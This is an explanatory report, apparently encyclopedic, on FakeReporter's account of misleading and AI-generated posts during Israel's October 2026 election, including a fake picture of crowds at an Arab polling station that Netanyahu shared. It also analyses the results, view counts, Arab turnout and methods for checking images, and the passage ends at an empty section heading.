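# FakeReporter's report on false and AI-generated content on Israel's election day, October 2026

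## What was the election, and who is FakeReporter?

Israel held a general election on 27 October 2026 to fill the 120 seats of its parliament, the Knesset. The next day FakeReporter, an Israeli non-profit that investigates false content and malicious activity online, published a report on misleading posts that spread during the vote, including an AI-generated picture that Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu shared. Much of what the public knows about the report comes from *תורים שלא היו, פתקים שלא הושחתו* ("Queues that never were, ballot slips that nobody spoiled") (Kahan, 2026), a story that the Israeli news site ynet published the same day.

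This was the first general election since 7 October 2023, when gunmen led by the Palestinian group Hamas killed about 1,200 people in Israel and took some 250 hostages to Gaza. Netanyahu was prime minister on the day of the attack and throughout the war that followed. His coalition lasted a full four-year term, which is rare in Israel, so voters had to wait three years after the attack to vote on his government. His main challenger, Gadi Eisenkot, is a former head of the military. Eisenkot joined the war cabinet after the attack, left the government in 2024 and went on to lead a new centrist party, Yashar. He and his allies promised a state commission of inquiry into 7 October, a term limit for prime ministers and military conscription for ultra-Orthodox men. Netanyahu's side campaigned mainly on security.

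### The result

The Central Elections Committee, the state body that runs national elections, published its final figures on 4 November. Of 7,331,981 registered voters, 5,717,397 voted. Turnout was 77.98%, more than seven percentage points higher than in the 2022 election. On election night, Ynet's *Israel election turnout hits 77.7%, highest in 25 years* (2026) gave a slightly lower figure because some ballots were still to come.

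| Bloc | Party | Leader | Votes | Seats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Netanyahu's bloc (53 seats) | Likud | Benjamin Netanyahu | 1,167,591 | 27 |
| | Otzma Yehudit | Itamar Ben-Gvir | 326,793 | 7 |
| | United Torah Judaism | Ya'akov Asher | 312,632 | 7 |
| | Shas | Aryeh Deri | 299,533 | 6 |
| | Religious Zionist Party–Zehut | Bezalel Smotrich | 290,549 | 6 |
| Eisenkot's bloc (48 seats) | Yashar | Gadi Eisenkot | 913,629 | 21 |
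| | Together | Naftali Bennett | 532,018 | 12 |
| | The Democrats | Yair Golan | 366,278 | 8 |
| | Yisrael Beiteinu | Avigdor Lieberman | 337,450 | 7 |
| Arab parties (19 seats) | Joint List | Yousef Jabareen | 500,755 | 11 |
| | Ra'am | Mansour Abbas | 337,720 | 8 |

Likud, the right-wing party that Netanyahu leads, stayed the largest in the Knesset. But his bloc fell from 64 seats to 53, short of the 61 votes a government normally needs. Exit polls had put Eisenkot's bloc ahead by 52 seats to 50. In the official count, Netanyahu's bloc led and the Arab parties looked like they might decide who would govern, according to the news agency AFP's report in The Straits Times, *Netanyahu bloc finishes in lead but short of majority* (2026).

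### Arab parties and the count to 61

Arab citizens make up about a fifth of Israel's population. In 2026, most Arab voters who back an Arab-led party had two choices: the Joint List, an alliance of Hadash, Ta'al and Balad, or Ra'am, an Islamist party that ran separately. The names are easy to confuse in English-language coverage. AFP's story, for example, calls the Joint List "the United Arab List", which is Ra'am's name in English. The two lists signed a surplus-vote agreement, so the Committee counted them as one list when it handed out leftover seats.

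*Israel Election 2026* (The Jerusalem Post, 2026) reported that the Arab parties won a record 19 seats between them and that neither of the larger blocs could reach the 61 needed for a majority without them. Israelis have long disagreed about whether a Jewish-led government should depend on Arab parties' votes. Ra'am broke with precedent in 2021 by joining a coalition under Naftali Bennett, and the right has campaigned against a repeat ever since. Netanyahu did so on election day, writing that if his supporters did not wake up, they would get "a government of Mansour Abbas and Ahmed Tibi", the leaders of Ra'am and Ta'al. Cornwell (2026) covered the post for Reuters in *Netanyahu warns of Arab voter surge in Israel's election* and reported that Arab politicians called the tactic racist and inflammatory.

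Such warnings have a basis in how Israel allocates seats. The whole country is one constituency, and any list with at least 3.25% of the valid vote (about 185,000 votes in 2026) gets seats in rough proportion to its support, so more votes for one camp mean fewer seats for the others. In the final count, a seat took about 45,000 votes.

The margin for the last few seats was much smaller. Israel awards each seat in turn to whichever list, or pair of lists with an agreement, would then have the most votes per seat. The Arab pair's 838,475 votes came to 44,130 per seat for 19 seats. The ultra-Orthodox pair, Shas and United Torah Judaism, was next in line, with 43,726 votes per seat if it had won a 14th. On these figures, about 7,700 fewer votes for the Arab lists would have moved one seat into Netanyahu's bloc. The bloc would still have been seven seats short of a majority.

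After the election, the Arab parties mattered in the way Netanyahu had warned, at least at first. *After meeting Netanyahu, Herzog to task Eisenkot with forming government* (Azulay, 2026) reported that 67 lawmakers, the sum of 48 and 19, had recommended Eisenkot to President Isaac Herzog. *Gadi Eisenkot receives Knesset mandate from President Isaac Herzog* (The Jerusalem Post, 2026) confirmed that both Arab parties had backed Eisenkot without committing to join a coalition. *Israel's Eisenkot faces deadline in bid to end Netanyahu era* (Lubell, 2026) reported that the talks ran close to a 6 December deadline, when Eisenkot had to announce a government or ask for two more weeks. By the next day, he had announced a minority government and was looking for more partners, *Israel's Gadi Eisenkot open to attacking Iran, party says* (Euronews, 2026) reported.

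### How an Israeli votes

Israelis vote on paper, and several of the false stories of election day make sense only to someone who knows the routine.

1. The voter goes to the polling station where the register lists them and shows an identity card or another accepted document with a photograph. A small panel, whose members come from rival parties, finds the name and marks it.
2. The panel gives the voter an empty official envelope.
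3. Behind a screen the voter finds a tray of printed ballot slips, with a pile for each party. Each slip bears the party's letters, for example מחל for Likud or ודם for the Joint List. The voter puts one slip into the envelope. Blank slips are there too, for anyone who prefers to write the letters by hand.
4. The voter comes out and drops the envelope into the box while the panel watches.
5. When voting ends, the panel compares the number of envelopes with the number of marked names, opens the envelopes and records each party's votes on a form for the Central Elections Committee.

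The tray is the weak point because each voter spends a moment alone with every party's slips, and a hostile voter can hide, crumple or scribble on them. Counters may reject a defaced slip, so a warning to check one's slip is reasonable advice in any Israeli election. A photograph of a damaged slip may well be real, but it doesn't prove that anyone is spoiling slips on a large scale. The Committee recorded 25,971 invalid votes of all kinds out of 5.7 million, or 0.45%.

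Other rumours concern double voting and vote buying. Marking the register makes it hard to vote twice at the same station. The screen makes it hard to buy votes reliably, because the buyer cannot see which slip the voter put in the envelope unless the voter photographs it.

Soldiers, hospital patients, prisoners and some others vote away from their home polling station. They put the sealed ballot envelope inside a second one that carries their details, which officials check against the register before opening the inner envelope. This takes days, so party totals always change after election night, which can look suspicious to people who don't expect it. Israel National News' *Final election results released* (2026) lists the work that remained after the Committee finished with these double envelopes on 30 October: re-examining data, correcting typing errors and going through queries from the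 public and the parties. These checks added 732 votes to the national total and changed no party's seats.

Representatives of the parties sit on the Committee, but a Supreme Court justice (Noam Sohlberg in 2026) chairs it and rules on complaints about campaign material. Its statements on election day therefore carry some weight as a check on claims from any side, though it has an interest in defending how it ran the vote.

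### Channel 14

Two items in FakeReporter's report began as stories from Channel 14, a right-wing television channel owned by Yitzchak Mirilashvili. JTA's *Is Netanyahu dead?*, a news agency story on wartime fakes, describes the channel as "widely seen as sympathetic" to Prime Minister Netanyahu. *The Patriots effect* (Lerner, 2024), a paper for the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford, traces the channel's rise and puts its best-known programme, "The Patriots", under the heading of propaganda in prime time. The Seventh Eye, an Israeli media criticism magazine, calls the channel a political tool for promoting Netanyahu and his government.

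The magazine is plainly hostile, but it supports its view with specific broadcasts. In one, a news presenter introduced a clip of Yoav Gallant, a former defence minister and rival of Netanyahu, as one found on an Iranian channel. About 20 seconds in, the presenter broke off, apologised and said the clip was an AI fake. The Seventh Eye traced it to WhatsApp and Telegram groups. Channel 14 responded that the clip had aired without verification, "in complete violation of procedures", and that it was investigating. The channel also showed a fake AI video of Herzi Halevi, then the military chief, and the army accused the channel of "deliberate incitement and humiliation of the IDF and its commanders during wartime".

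FakeReporter had also identified fake content on Channel 14 before the election. During the war with Iran in early 2026, the channel aired a video and told viewers it showed a crowd in Tehran chanting "Bibi joon", which is Persian for something like "dear Bibi", Netanyahu's nickname. FakeReporter later found that the chant was AI-generated. JTA reported the group's conclusion but not how the group reached it, so the case is better evidence of the kind of work FakeReporter does than of its reliability. Channel 12, a larger rival of Channel 14, also aired misleading footage that month, presenting a clip from a flight simulator as American bombers over Iran. Its correspondent apologised on air. Channel 14 showed the same clip more than once.

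### FakeReporter

Achiya Schatz, who runs FakeReporter, started it with other activists in 2020. That summer, thousands of Israelis were demonstrating against Netanyahu outside the prime minister's residence on Balfour Street in Jerusalem. New Israel Fund's *Learnings from our event with Fake Reporter* gives Schatz's account of the founding. A far-right mob attacked Schatz, who was live-streaming one of the protests. The police then asked for the hard drives, although the footage was publicly available online, and Schatz concluded that they were not equipped to deal with online threats.

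Members of the public send FakeReporter posts that look suspicious. Its researchers trace the accounts behind them, look for signs that those accounts are acting together, and check whether pictures and recordings are genuine. Outsiders can judge some of this work fairly easily. For example, if the group calls a picture AI-generated, other people can examine the same picture. Attribution, or establishing who runs a network of accounts, is harder to verify from outside because it often depends on technical traces that investigators keep to themselves.

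The group has investigated foreign operations since its early days. The encyclopedia entry *FakeReporter* credits it with exposing, in 2021, Iranian agents who had entered Israeli WhatsApp and Telegram groups. Its targets before the 2026 vote were more often domestic. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarised Schatz's interview with Davide Lerner, the journalist who had written the study of Channel 14. Schatz told Lerner that the group had uncovered an AI-powered network of automated accounts campaigning for Itamar Ben-Gvir, the far-right leader of Otzma Yehudit, as well as influence operations by text message, Telegram and WhatsApp. Schatz said that the campaign's most widely shared conspiracy stories alleged treason inside the security services, and that others targeted Arab citizens. Schatz worried less about deepfakes alone than about small campaigns for narrow audiences, which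 AI makes easier to run because nobody has to write each message.

FakeReporter's origins and connections could give people reason to suspect it of a political slant. It grew out of an attack on an anti-Netanyahu protest. Another co-founder, Ori Kol, also founded Mehazkim, which the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *The basis for democratic discourse in the age of social media* describes as Israel's largest liberal-leaning digital movement. The British arm of the New Israel Fund, a charity that supports liberal and human-rights groups in Israel, has raised money for FakeReporter through a Passover appeal. Netanyahu has treated the New Israel Fund as an opponent for years and called for a parliamentary inquiry into it in 2018.

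These ties matter a good deal for which fakes the group finds, but little for whether a particular picture came from an image generator, which people of any politics can test. A group that depends on tips will see more of whatever its followers dislike and report, so if those followers lean one way, its findings will too. The Ben-Gvir network, the Tehran chant and the posts that Netanyahu shared all embarrassed the Israeli right. The right may have spread more fakes in this period, or FakeReporter and its followers may have looked harder there, and a list of confirmed fakes isn't enough to determine which.

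## What did the report find, and what do its numbers mean?

FakeReporter published its report on Wednesday 28 October 2026, less than a day after the polls closed. Its researchers had gathered misleading posts by politicians, online influencers and media outlets. They put the combined views at more than 3 million, Kahan reported. More than 2 million of those came from one post, in which Netanyahu shared an AI-generated picture of a crowded polling station.

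### The items

The verdicts below are FakeReporter's as Kahan relayed them, so some of the stronger adjectives may be ynet's own. A dash marks an unknown.

| Item | Origin and spread | Views | AI used? | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unusually heavy crowds at Arab polling stations, with a picture of one in Sakhnin, an Arab city in the north | Channel 14 report; Netanyahu shared it on X, then coalition lawmakers such as Almog Cohen and media figures such as Yinon Magal amplified it | Over 2 million | Yes | Picture entirely fake, from an AI image generator |
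| Spoiling of right-wing parties' ballot slips, with a picture of a crumpled slip | Channel 14 report; Netanyahu shared it | Hundreds of thousands | None reported | False report; the Central Elections Committee found no evidence of systematic spoiling |
| Senior Ra'am figures brought a truck with 8 million shekels in cash to hand out to voters | "Israel News Uncensored", an anonymous Telegram channel with 123,000 followers | — | None reported | Baseless invention |
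| Sheikh Muwaffaq Tarif, spiritual leader of Israel's Druze minority, told the community to vote Likud | An X account called "Melukadim News" | — | None reported | False, and already debunked before the election |
| Use of the image of Shiri Bibas, an Israeli mother killed in captivity in Gaza | — | — | — | Misleading |
| An online network | Linked to Iran | — | — | Suspected Iranian interference |

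Some of these verdicts are easier to check than others. The Druze story distorts an old message in which Tarif thanked Netanyahu for helping Druze in Syria, and anyone who finds the original can compare the two. The main evidence on the ballot slips is the Committee's statement that a thorough check had found nothing systematic and that officials dealt with isolated cases at once. The truck story is harder to check because nobody can prove that a truck did not exist. The lack of evidence for it is a good reason to disbelieve it, but weaker proof than the original of a distorted message.

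The Sakhnin picture required a judgement about how it was made. Two weeks before the vote, Blizovsky (2026) warned in *לא רק דיפ־פייק* ("Not just deepfakes"), an article for the Israeli science site Hayadan, that odd-looking fingers or badly synchronised lips are not a scientific test. Ordinary editing and compression can leave similar flaws.

The Joint List called the picture a fake before FakeReporter did. It made the accusation on election day, according to EconoTimes' *Joint List Says Netanyahu Used AI-Generated Image to Portray Arab Turnout* (2026), and Middle East Monitor's *Arab alliance accuses Netanyahu of using fake image to exaggerate voter turnout* (2026) appeared about five hours before the polls closed. Because the Joint List had an obvious interest in making the accusation, the later check by FakeReporter's researchers is more useful than the accusation alone.

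In an X post that Wednesday, which Kahan's story embeds, FakeReporter also warned of a conspiracy theory. Government supporters had been claiming since the day before that turnout in Arab towns was "illogical" and pointed to fraud, bribery or foreign interference. The group called the claims unfounded and named Yair Netanyahu, the prime minister's son, as one of the people spreading them most widely. It is unclear whether the 3 million views include posts making these claims, which were still spreading when the report came out.

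### Counting the views

The picture's 2 million views are two thirds of the 3 million total, but both figures are minimums, so the real share could be quite different. It would be about half if the picture had just over 2 million views and the total was close to 4 million, and over 90% if the picture had close to 3 million and the total was just over 3 million.

Kahan said the ballot-slip post had hundreds of thousands of views, so it adds at least 200,000. If the 2 million and 3 million figures are accurate, Netanyahu's two posts account for between 73% and 97% of the views FakeReporter counted, leaving between 100,000 and 800,000 for all the other items combined. The headline total therefore depends mostly on the reach of the prime minister's account.

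X counts a view whenever it displays a post to a logged-in user, anywhere in the app, even if the user scrolls past without reading it. Someone who sees the same post on a phone and later on a computer can add two views. If the average viewer saw Netanyahu's post twice, 2 million views would mean 1 million accounts, and some of those accounts belong to people abroad, people too young to vote and perhaps bots. The 2 million views therefore don't mean that a third of the 5.7 million Israelis who voted saw the picture.

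Three million is almost certainly too low, though, as a count of how often these items appeared on a screen. A view count covers only a particular post, so it leaves out screenshots, fresh uploads, copies in private chats and television. In August, Al-Monitor (2026) carried an AFP story that included FakeReporter's estimate that nearly a fifth of the disinformation campaigns it had identified got some of their material into Israeli media as genuine information. The view counts of the original posts would not include the audience for that coverage. On election day, two of the stories went the other way, from Channel 14 to Netanyahu, and the count also leaves out people who saw them only on the channel.

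Even if the total of 2 million views is too low for all displays of the picture, it could be too high for displays to people who had yet to vote and believed the picture was real. X's public counter does not separate views before the polls closed at 10 p.m. from views the next morning, or people who believed the picture from people who had come to look at a fake they had read about. The accusation was already in the news on election day, so some of the views probably came from people who knew that the picture was in dispute.

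### How much of it was AI?

Of the four items with a clear origin, only the Sakhnin picture depended on AI. It was a quarter of the items but got at least half of the views, so journalists could cite the report in a headline about either AI or ordinary lies.

The truck and Druze stories needed only text, which a chatbot may have written but anyone with a phone could have typed. For the Druze story, the account reused a lie that fact-checkers had already debunked. The ballot-slip story came with a picture, but crumpling a piece of paper and photographing it takes a few seconds.

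A genuine photograph of a queue might have drawn as large an audience as the AI-generated Sakhnin picture. Netanyahu's two posts allow a rough comparison, because both shared reports from the same channel on the same day. The post with the AI picture got at least twice as many views as the post about ballot slips, but the subjects were different too. Arab turnout was one of Netanyahu's main themes that day, and other politicians and broadcasters spread the post with the AI picture further.

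Evidence from the rest of the campaign doesn't suggest that using AI is enough to attract an audience. Einhorn's (2026) review for the Israeli business newspaper Globes, *בחירות ה־AI הראשונות הסתיימו. מה למדנו מהן?* ("The first AI election is over. What did we learn from it?"), found that the parties that posted more AI pictures and videos did not always get more of a response. The review compares how much the parties posted, so it can't show whether a single AI picture does better than a single photograph.

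The AI-generated picture of a packed polling station looked like proof, so it was harder to dismiss than a line of text about "unusual loads." The claim was not entirely made up. EconoTimes reported that Ahmad Tibi, a Joint List politician, said on election day that turnout in Arab towns was higher than in the past, though still well behind turnout in Jewish towns. FakeReporter's verdict covers only the picture, so the turnout figures need checking separately.

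### "Flooded" and "orchestrated"

Kahan wrote that misleading information "flooded" social networks on election day and called the posts about Arab turnout an "orchestrated" scare campaign. The published evidence doesn't support either description very well.

The report lists about half a dozen items, and 3 million views is a small number for a whole country on election day. If each of the 5.7 million people who voted saw just 50 posts that day across all platforms, that would make 285 million views, of which 3 million is about 1%. The 50 is only an illustration, and the 3 million is an undercount, but the true number would have to be far higher for "flooded" to describe what a typical user saw.

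Einhorn (2026), in *לקראת הבחירות* ("Ahead of the election"), reported a jump in deepfakes in campaign material in mid-October, with 35 items on each of three consecutive days. That count isn't directly comparable with FakeReporter's handful of items, because a deepfake in a party's campaign video may be an obvious joke, while FakeReporter was looking for posts that mislead, with or without AI. One false picture from a prime minister on voting day could also do more harm than 35 cartoonish videos.

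Kahan describes Channel 14 running a report, Netanyahu sharing it, and Cohen and Magal helping to spread it, all openly. That sequence doesn't establish the planning that "orchestrated" implies. Magal presents "The Patriots" on Channel 14 and Cohen sat in Netanyahu's coalition, so they hardly needed instructions to share the prime minister's post.

The theme was clearly deliberate, since Netanyahu gave other warnings about Arab turnout that day. But repeating a message to get out the vote is ordinary for a party leader, and it doesn't show that anyone planned the fake picture or arranged for others to share it. Netanyahu may have taken the picture from Channel 14 without knowing it was fake. The case for "orchestrated" would be stronger with identical wording from supposedly unconnected accounts, posts timed to the minute or leaked instructions.

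FakeReporter has offered evidence of that kind before. Blizovsky describes its investigation of more than 100 fake Instagram profiles, some with AI-generated photographs, that posed as ordinary Israelis. The profiles praised Itamar Ben-Gvir and attacked Bezalel Smotrich, the former general Ofer Winter and Channel 14. The researchers pointed to patterns in whom the profiles followed, ties to accounts connected with people in the Otzma Yehudit campaign, and similarities to an earlier network. Blizovsky cautioned that even patterns like these support a suspicion of organised activity but don't prove who ordered or paid for it.

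Blizovsky also proposes four levels for judging AI in elections: the technology can do something, someone has used it, people have spread the result in a coordinated way, and it has changed how people voted. The Sakhnin picture reaches the second level. Of the items on FakeReporter's list, the network with links to Iran is the most likely to reach the third, because running a hidden network takes some coordination, though that doesn't show who ran it.

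### What a one-day list leaves out

The report lists false posts without a total to compare them with, so it can show that particular posts were false and roughly how widely they spread, but not what share of election-day posts misled people or whether that share was higher than on any other day. Readers also can't tell from the list what FakeReporter checked and rejected. People are more likely to report posts that are already well known. All four items with a clear origin helped Netanyahu's camp or hurt its Arab opponents, but as with the group's earlier findings, the list alone can't explain why.

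Researchers can avoid some of this by deciding in advance what to count and then counting all of it. The Seventh Eye listed false and illegitimate campaign narratives before the election and tracked them on five television channels in June and July. More than half of the instances were on Channel 14. The magazine is critical of that channel, but its count also showed that the public broadcaster, Kan 11, aired such narratives more often than the commercial Channels 12 and 13, a result that the magazine called troubling and that a list of the day's most notorious fakes would probably have missed.

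On social media, the nearest equivalent was a project at the Open University of Israel under Anat Ben-David. Weisberg (2026) explained in *ליברמן ואיזנקוט רוכבים על סוס?* ("Lieberman and Eisenkot riding a horse?") that the project monitored the accounts of parties and candidates and identified where they used AI. This makes it possible to compare AI use across weeks and parties. But a project that follows only official accounts would not pick up a story about a truck full of cash on an anonymous Telegram channel. A group like FakeReporter is useful for finding such stories.

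Private messages are the largest gap for all researchers. WhatsApp groups are closed and encrypted, and WhatsApp publishes no view counts for them, so researchers see only what a member passes on. They can watch Telegram's public channels more easily, but not its private groups. This gap matters a great deal in Israel. IWPR's *Israel*, an article from the Institute for War & Peace Reporting, describes millions of Israelis turning to messaging apps for news of Iranian missile launches in early 2026 and finding large amounts of disinformation there. Forwarded messages may have brought the truck story to far more people than the channel that posted it did, or to hardly anyone.

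Surveys can cover what people see in private chats, but they rely on people's judgement and memory. CTech's *AI Enters the Israeli Election* reports an Israel Internet Association poll, taken before the election, in which about 71% of Israelis said they had come across election-related fake news frequently or occasionally and about 15% said they had not seen any. Those answers cover weeks or months, and respondents can use "fake news" to mean anything they disbelieve or dislike. Someone who believed a fake, such as the Sakhnin picture, would have had no reason to mention it.

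## Was the picture of crowds at an Arab polling station fake?

The picture of a packed polling station in Sakhnin was almost certainly fake, but the claim it illustrated was largely true. FakeReporter judged the picture fake, and a BBC investigation also found that Netanyahu had used fake pictures to warn of Arab turnout. Arab citizens voted in unusually large numbers that day, probably at their highest rate in decades.

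### What Netanyahu posted

The Sakhnin picture accompanied Channel 14's report of "unusual loads". Netanyahu shared both on X, and Cohen and Magal then spread his post. Kahan's account doesn't establish who made the picture or whether anyone at Channel 14 knew it was fake.

Netanyahu's post was one of a series on the same theme. *Netanyahu warns of high Arab voter turnout* (2026), from the Turkish state news agency Anadolu, quotes one in which he wrote that buses were heading to polling stations and that "huge lines are being reported in Arab communities", while right-wing strongholds "are not waking up". In another, he told Likud supporters that nobody should stay home: "No beach, no barbecue." In a third, embedded in Kahan's story, he contrasted higher than usual turnout in the Arab sector with low turnout among right-wing voters.

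Netanyahu's allies also drew attention to Arab turnout. Itamar Ben-Gvir called it "crazy", and Bezalel Smotrich's party said Smotrich had stopped campaigning to hold an emergency meeting about it, Cornwell reported. Witnesses described people driving through Jerusalem in cars with Likud flags, playing the Islamic call to prayer and urging others to vote because "Arabs are voting".

### How to check a picture like this

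Kahan gives the result of FakeReporter's check but not the method. Some methods of testing such a picture can prove much more than others.

Most people start by looking for mistakes. Older image generators often drew hands with too many fingers, faces in a crowd that merged, and signs with made-up letters. Signs are especially useful to check in a picture of a polling station, which should have official notices in Hebrew and Arabic. But newer generators make fewer such mistakes, so a picture without any could still be fake. The compression that Blizovsky warned about can also smudge the faces at the back of a genuine crowd after a phone, a messaging app and X have each processed the file. Visible errors are therefore a good reason to check further, but they don't settle whether a picture is fake.

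Some AI image generators add a hidden mark to their pictures. Google's mark, SynthID, changes the colours of pixels across the whole picture too faintly for people to see, and a matching detector looks for the pattern. The mark usually survives moderate cropping and compression. Finding it is strong evidence that Google's AI made or edited the picture, because a camera is very unlikely to produce the same pattern by chance. A picture without the mark may still be AI-generated, since some generators don't add one. Another system, Content Credentials, attaches a signed record of how someone made the file, but a screenshot doesn't keep that record and many platforms remove it.

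Such checks can identify the company whose tool made a picture. Forensic analysis tied pictures from the prime minister's office to Google's AI, according to *How Netanyahu's office used Google AI to fabricate a Trump Nobel win*, a report by EBU Spotlight, the fact-checking network of Europe's public broadcasters.

Detection software is a third option. Developers train it on large numbers of real and AI-generated pictures, and it estimates how likely a new picture is to be AI-generated. It can flag real pictures and miss AI-generated ones, and it is less accurate on compressed files and on pictures from generators that were not in its training data. A high score from one detector is only a reason to investigate further. High scores from several detectors are stronger evidence, but detectors trained on similar pictures may all make the same mistake.

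The least technical check on the Sakhnin picture, comparing it with the place and date given for it, may be the most useful. Sakhnin is a city of about 30,000 people with a limited number of polling stations, many of them in schools. A researcher can compare the gates, walls and hills in the picture with photographs of those buildings, compare the light with that day's weather, and ask people who voted there. If the building isn't in Sakhnin, the caption is false, but the picture could still be a real photograph of another town rather than AI-generated. A match wouldn't prove the picture is real, because many generators can add a crowd to a photograph of a real building.

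Researchers can also look for the original of a suspect picture. EBU Spotlight's *Israeli Foreign Minister posted doctored image of Hezbollah chief featuring AI-generated material* describes a picture of Hezbollah's leader, Hassan Nasrallah, that Israel Katz, then foreign minister, posted in September 2024. The fact-checkers found a photograph of Nasrallah that had been on the stock-picture site Shutterstock since 2023, and concluded that someone had put the head from a photograph onto an AI-generated scene.

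A picture can therefore be part photograph and part AI. According to Kahan, FakeReporter concluded that the Sakhnin picture was entirely fake, which is a stronger claim than saying someone had altered it. A few odd faces wouldn't be enough to support that claim, and neither would a hidden mark if the same mark can appear on edited photographs.

The verdict is credible even without the method, for two reasons. The first is the BBC investigation, which Sky News Arabia reported in *نتنياهو يستخدم "صورا مزيفة" للتحذير من إقبال الناخبين العرب* ("Netanyahu uses 'fake pictures' to warn of Arab voter turnout") (2026). The second is that many people in a real crowd of that size would have had phones. If the picture were genuine, its defenders could easily answer the accusation with the photographer's original file or other pictures of the same queue.

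People also make the opposite mistake and take real footage for AI. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, a rumour spread that Netanyahu was dead. Tuquero (2026), in *A narrative that Netanyahu died spread widely on social media*, traced the rumour for the American fact-checking site PolitiFact and found that accusations that the Israeli government had used AI contributed to it. Citizen Lab's *Netanyahu Posts 'Proof of Life' Video* (2026) quotes Alberto Fittarelli, a researcher at the Canadian group, as saying that Netanyahu's need to prove he was alive and not AI-generated "shows that the risk cuts both ways". So the Joint List's accusation needed checking as much as the picture did.

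### Sakhnin or Rahat?

The reports give different locations for the supposed crowd. FakeReporter's finding is about a picture of Sakhnin, in the Galilee. According to EconoTimes, relaying Anadolu, the Joint List complained about a picture that Netanyahu described as a crowd outside a polling station in Rahat. Rahat is a Bedouin city in the Negev, about 170 kilometres south of Sakhnin.

Perhaps Netanyahu posted only one picture and somebody got the town wrong. Both accounts describe the same politician making the same point on the same day, and neither mentions a second fake crowd.

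Other details fit better with there having been two pictures than one. According to Kahan, Netanyahu passed on a report from Channel 14, while Anadolu mentions no television report and says Netanyahu described the scene. Cornwell wrote that the image included women in niqabs, veils that leave only the eyes uncovered. Few Arab women in Israel wear niqabs, and those who do are more likely to live in Bedouin communities in the south, so this detail fits Rahat better than Sakhnin. Sky News Arabia also refers to fake "pictures" in the plural.

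Each of these clues is weak, because an image generator can put niqabs in any town and a headline writer can use a plural loosely. It seems somewhat more likely that there were two pictures than one, but the reports don't settle it.

If there were two pictures, FakeReporter's verdict covers only the Sakhnin one and doesn't confirm the Joint List's complaint about Rahat. The BBC's finding might confirm it, if the BBC examined the Rahat picture. The 2 million views would also be for the Sakhnin post alone, so the total for both fakes would be higher.

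### The photograph of Ahmad Tibi and a bus

Netanyahu also shared a photograph of Ahmad Tibi next to a bus. EconoTimes reported that Tibi had posted it days earlier, but Netanyahu linked the bus to transporting voters and cited reports of long queues in Arab towns. This was probably the post about buses that Anadolu quoted, since the content is the same.

The post misled people by making an old photograph look like news from election day. Nobody has suggested that the photograph was AI-generated, so a hidden watermark or an AI detector would not have helped. But anyone who scrolled back through Tibi's posts could have found the original and its date.

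Even if the photograph of the politician beside a bus had been taken on election day, it would not have been evidence of anything improper, because driving supporters to the polls is ordinary campaigning in Israel. Its advantage over a picture of an anonymous crowd was that Netanyahu's supporters would recognise the man in it. Netanyahu was telling them that day that they might wake up to a government of Abbas and Tibi.

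### Was Arab turnout unusual?

Turnout was high across the country. By 2 p.m., 44.9% of voters had cast a ballot, according to *Israel's Netanyahu resorting to racist scare tactics in last-ditch effort* (Graham-Harrison, 2026). By 4 p.m., the figure was 55.7%, which Cornwell described as the fastest pace on record.

Those figures are national, and reports from Arab towns during the day were vaguer. i24NEWS's *Netanyahu revives 'the Arabs are flocking' warning* (2026) reported that turnout there climbed throughout the day, with busy polling stations and, in the mixed city of Lod, convoys of honking cars. Tibi's remark that Arab towns still lagged well behind Jewish ones came from a video recorded before the polls closed.

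By the next day, early estimates put Arab turnout at about 80%, above the national average, according to Zoubi (2026), *How Ben Gvir and Smotrich helped drive historic Arab voter turnout*, an article in the left-wing +972 Magazine. Polls before the election had suggested 70% at most. Tibi may still have been right about the gap when he recorded the video, because Arab voters could have caught up in the evening. He and Netanyahu, who said that the right was asleep, were both telling their own voters that the other side was ahead, and both had a reason to do so.

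Israel doesn't record voters' ethnicity, so researchers have to estimate Arab turnout, usually from towns where nearly everyone is Arab. This leaves out Arab residents of mixed cities such as Haifa. The Arab figures below are rounded, and the one for 2026 is Zoubi's early figure.

| Election | Arab turnout | National turnout | Seats for Arab-led lists |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 2015 | 64% | 72.3% | 13 |
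| April 2019 | 49% | 68.5% | 10 |
| September 2019 | 59% | 69.8% | 13 |
| March 2020 | 65% | 71.5% | 15 |
| March 2021 | 45% | 67.4% | 10 |
| November 2022 | 53% | 70.6% | 10 |
| October 2026 | 80% | 78.0% | 19 |

The official results can be used to check the 80% turnout estimate. Arab citizens make up about 17% of eligible voters, or about 1.25 million people. This is less than their share of the population, partly because they are younger on average. The Joint List and Ra'am together won 838,475 votes, equal to 67% of the number of eligible Arab voters. But some Arab citizens vote for other parties. If 80% to 90% of Arab voters chose one of the two lists, in line with recent elections, Arab turnout was between 75% and 84%. The calculation depends on the 17% figure and ignores the small number of Jewish voters who back the Joint List, but it makes an estimate of around 80% look reasonable.

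Arab-led lists won about 511,000 votes in 2022, so their total rose by nearly two thirds in four years. Growth in the number of eligible voters explains only a small part of the increase.

Zoubi, who spent the day outside polling stations in Arab communities, attributes the surge mainly to anger at Ben-Gvir and Smotrich. In earlier elections, people Zoubi asked about voting often said there was nobody to vote for, but this time the usual reply was "Of course I'm voting." Zoubi describes women over 90 arriving to vote in Nazareth, where turnout was barely 48% in the previous election. Local loyalty also helped, as the Joint List's eighth candidate was from the village of Iksal and its leader, Yousef Jabareen, was from Umm al-Fahm. Cornwell mentions a rise in violent crime in Arab communities during the coalition's four years, and Ben-Gvir's policy of demolishing illegally built Arab homes.

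These ordinary reasons to vote are relevant to the theory, which FakeReporter attributed in part to Yair Netanyahu, that turnout in Arab towns was too high to be real. A jump from 53% to about 80% is very large, but polls had predicted a big rise, and reporters saw the queues.

### Was the right staying at home?

Netanyahu's posts also claimed that right-wing voters were not turning out. The evidence for this is much weaker. If Arab turnout was 80%, turnout among everyone else was about 78%, up from about 74% in 2022 by the same calculation. Jewish turnout therefore probably rose, though by far less than Arab turnout.

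Turnout on the right alone is harder to estimate. The parties in Netanyahu's bloc won about 2.4 million votes, up 4% from 2.3 million in 2022, while the total number of votes cast rose by 19%. Some of the bloc's former supporters may have stayed at home, and others may have voted for Eisenkot or Bennett. It's impossible to tell from vote totals how many did each, and nobody had those totals in the middle of the afternoon.

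The Sakhnin picture therefore illustrated the better supported half of what Netanyahu was saying. Press photographers were at polling stations in Arab towns that day, including Tayibe and Nazareth, so he could have made the same point with a real photograph, though it would have shown only the crowds that were there.

### The warning of 2015

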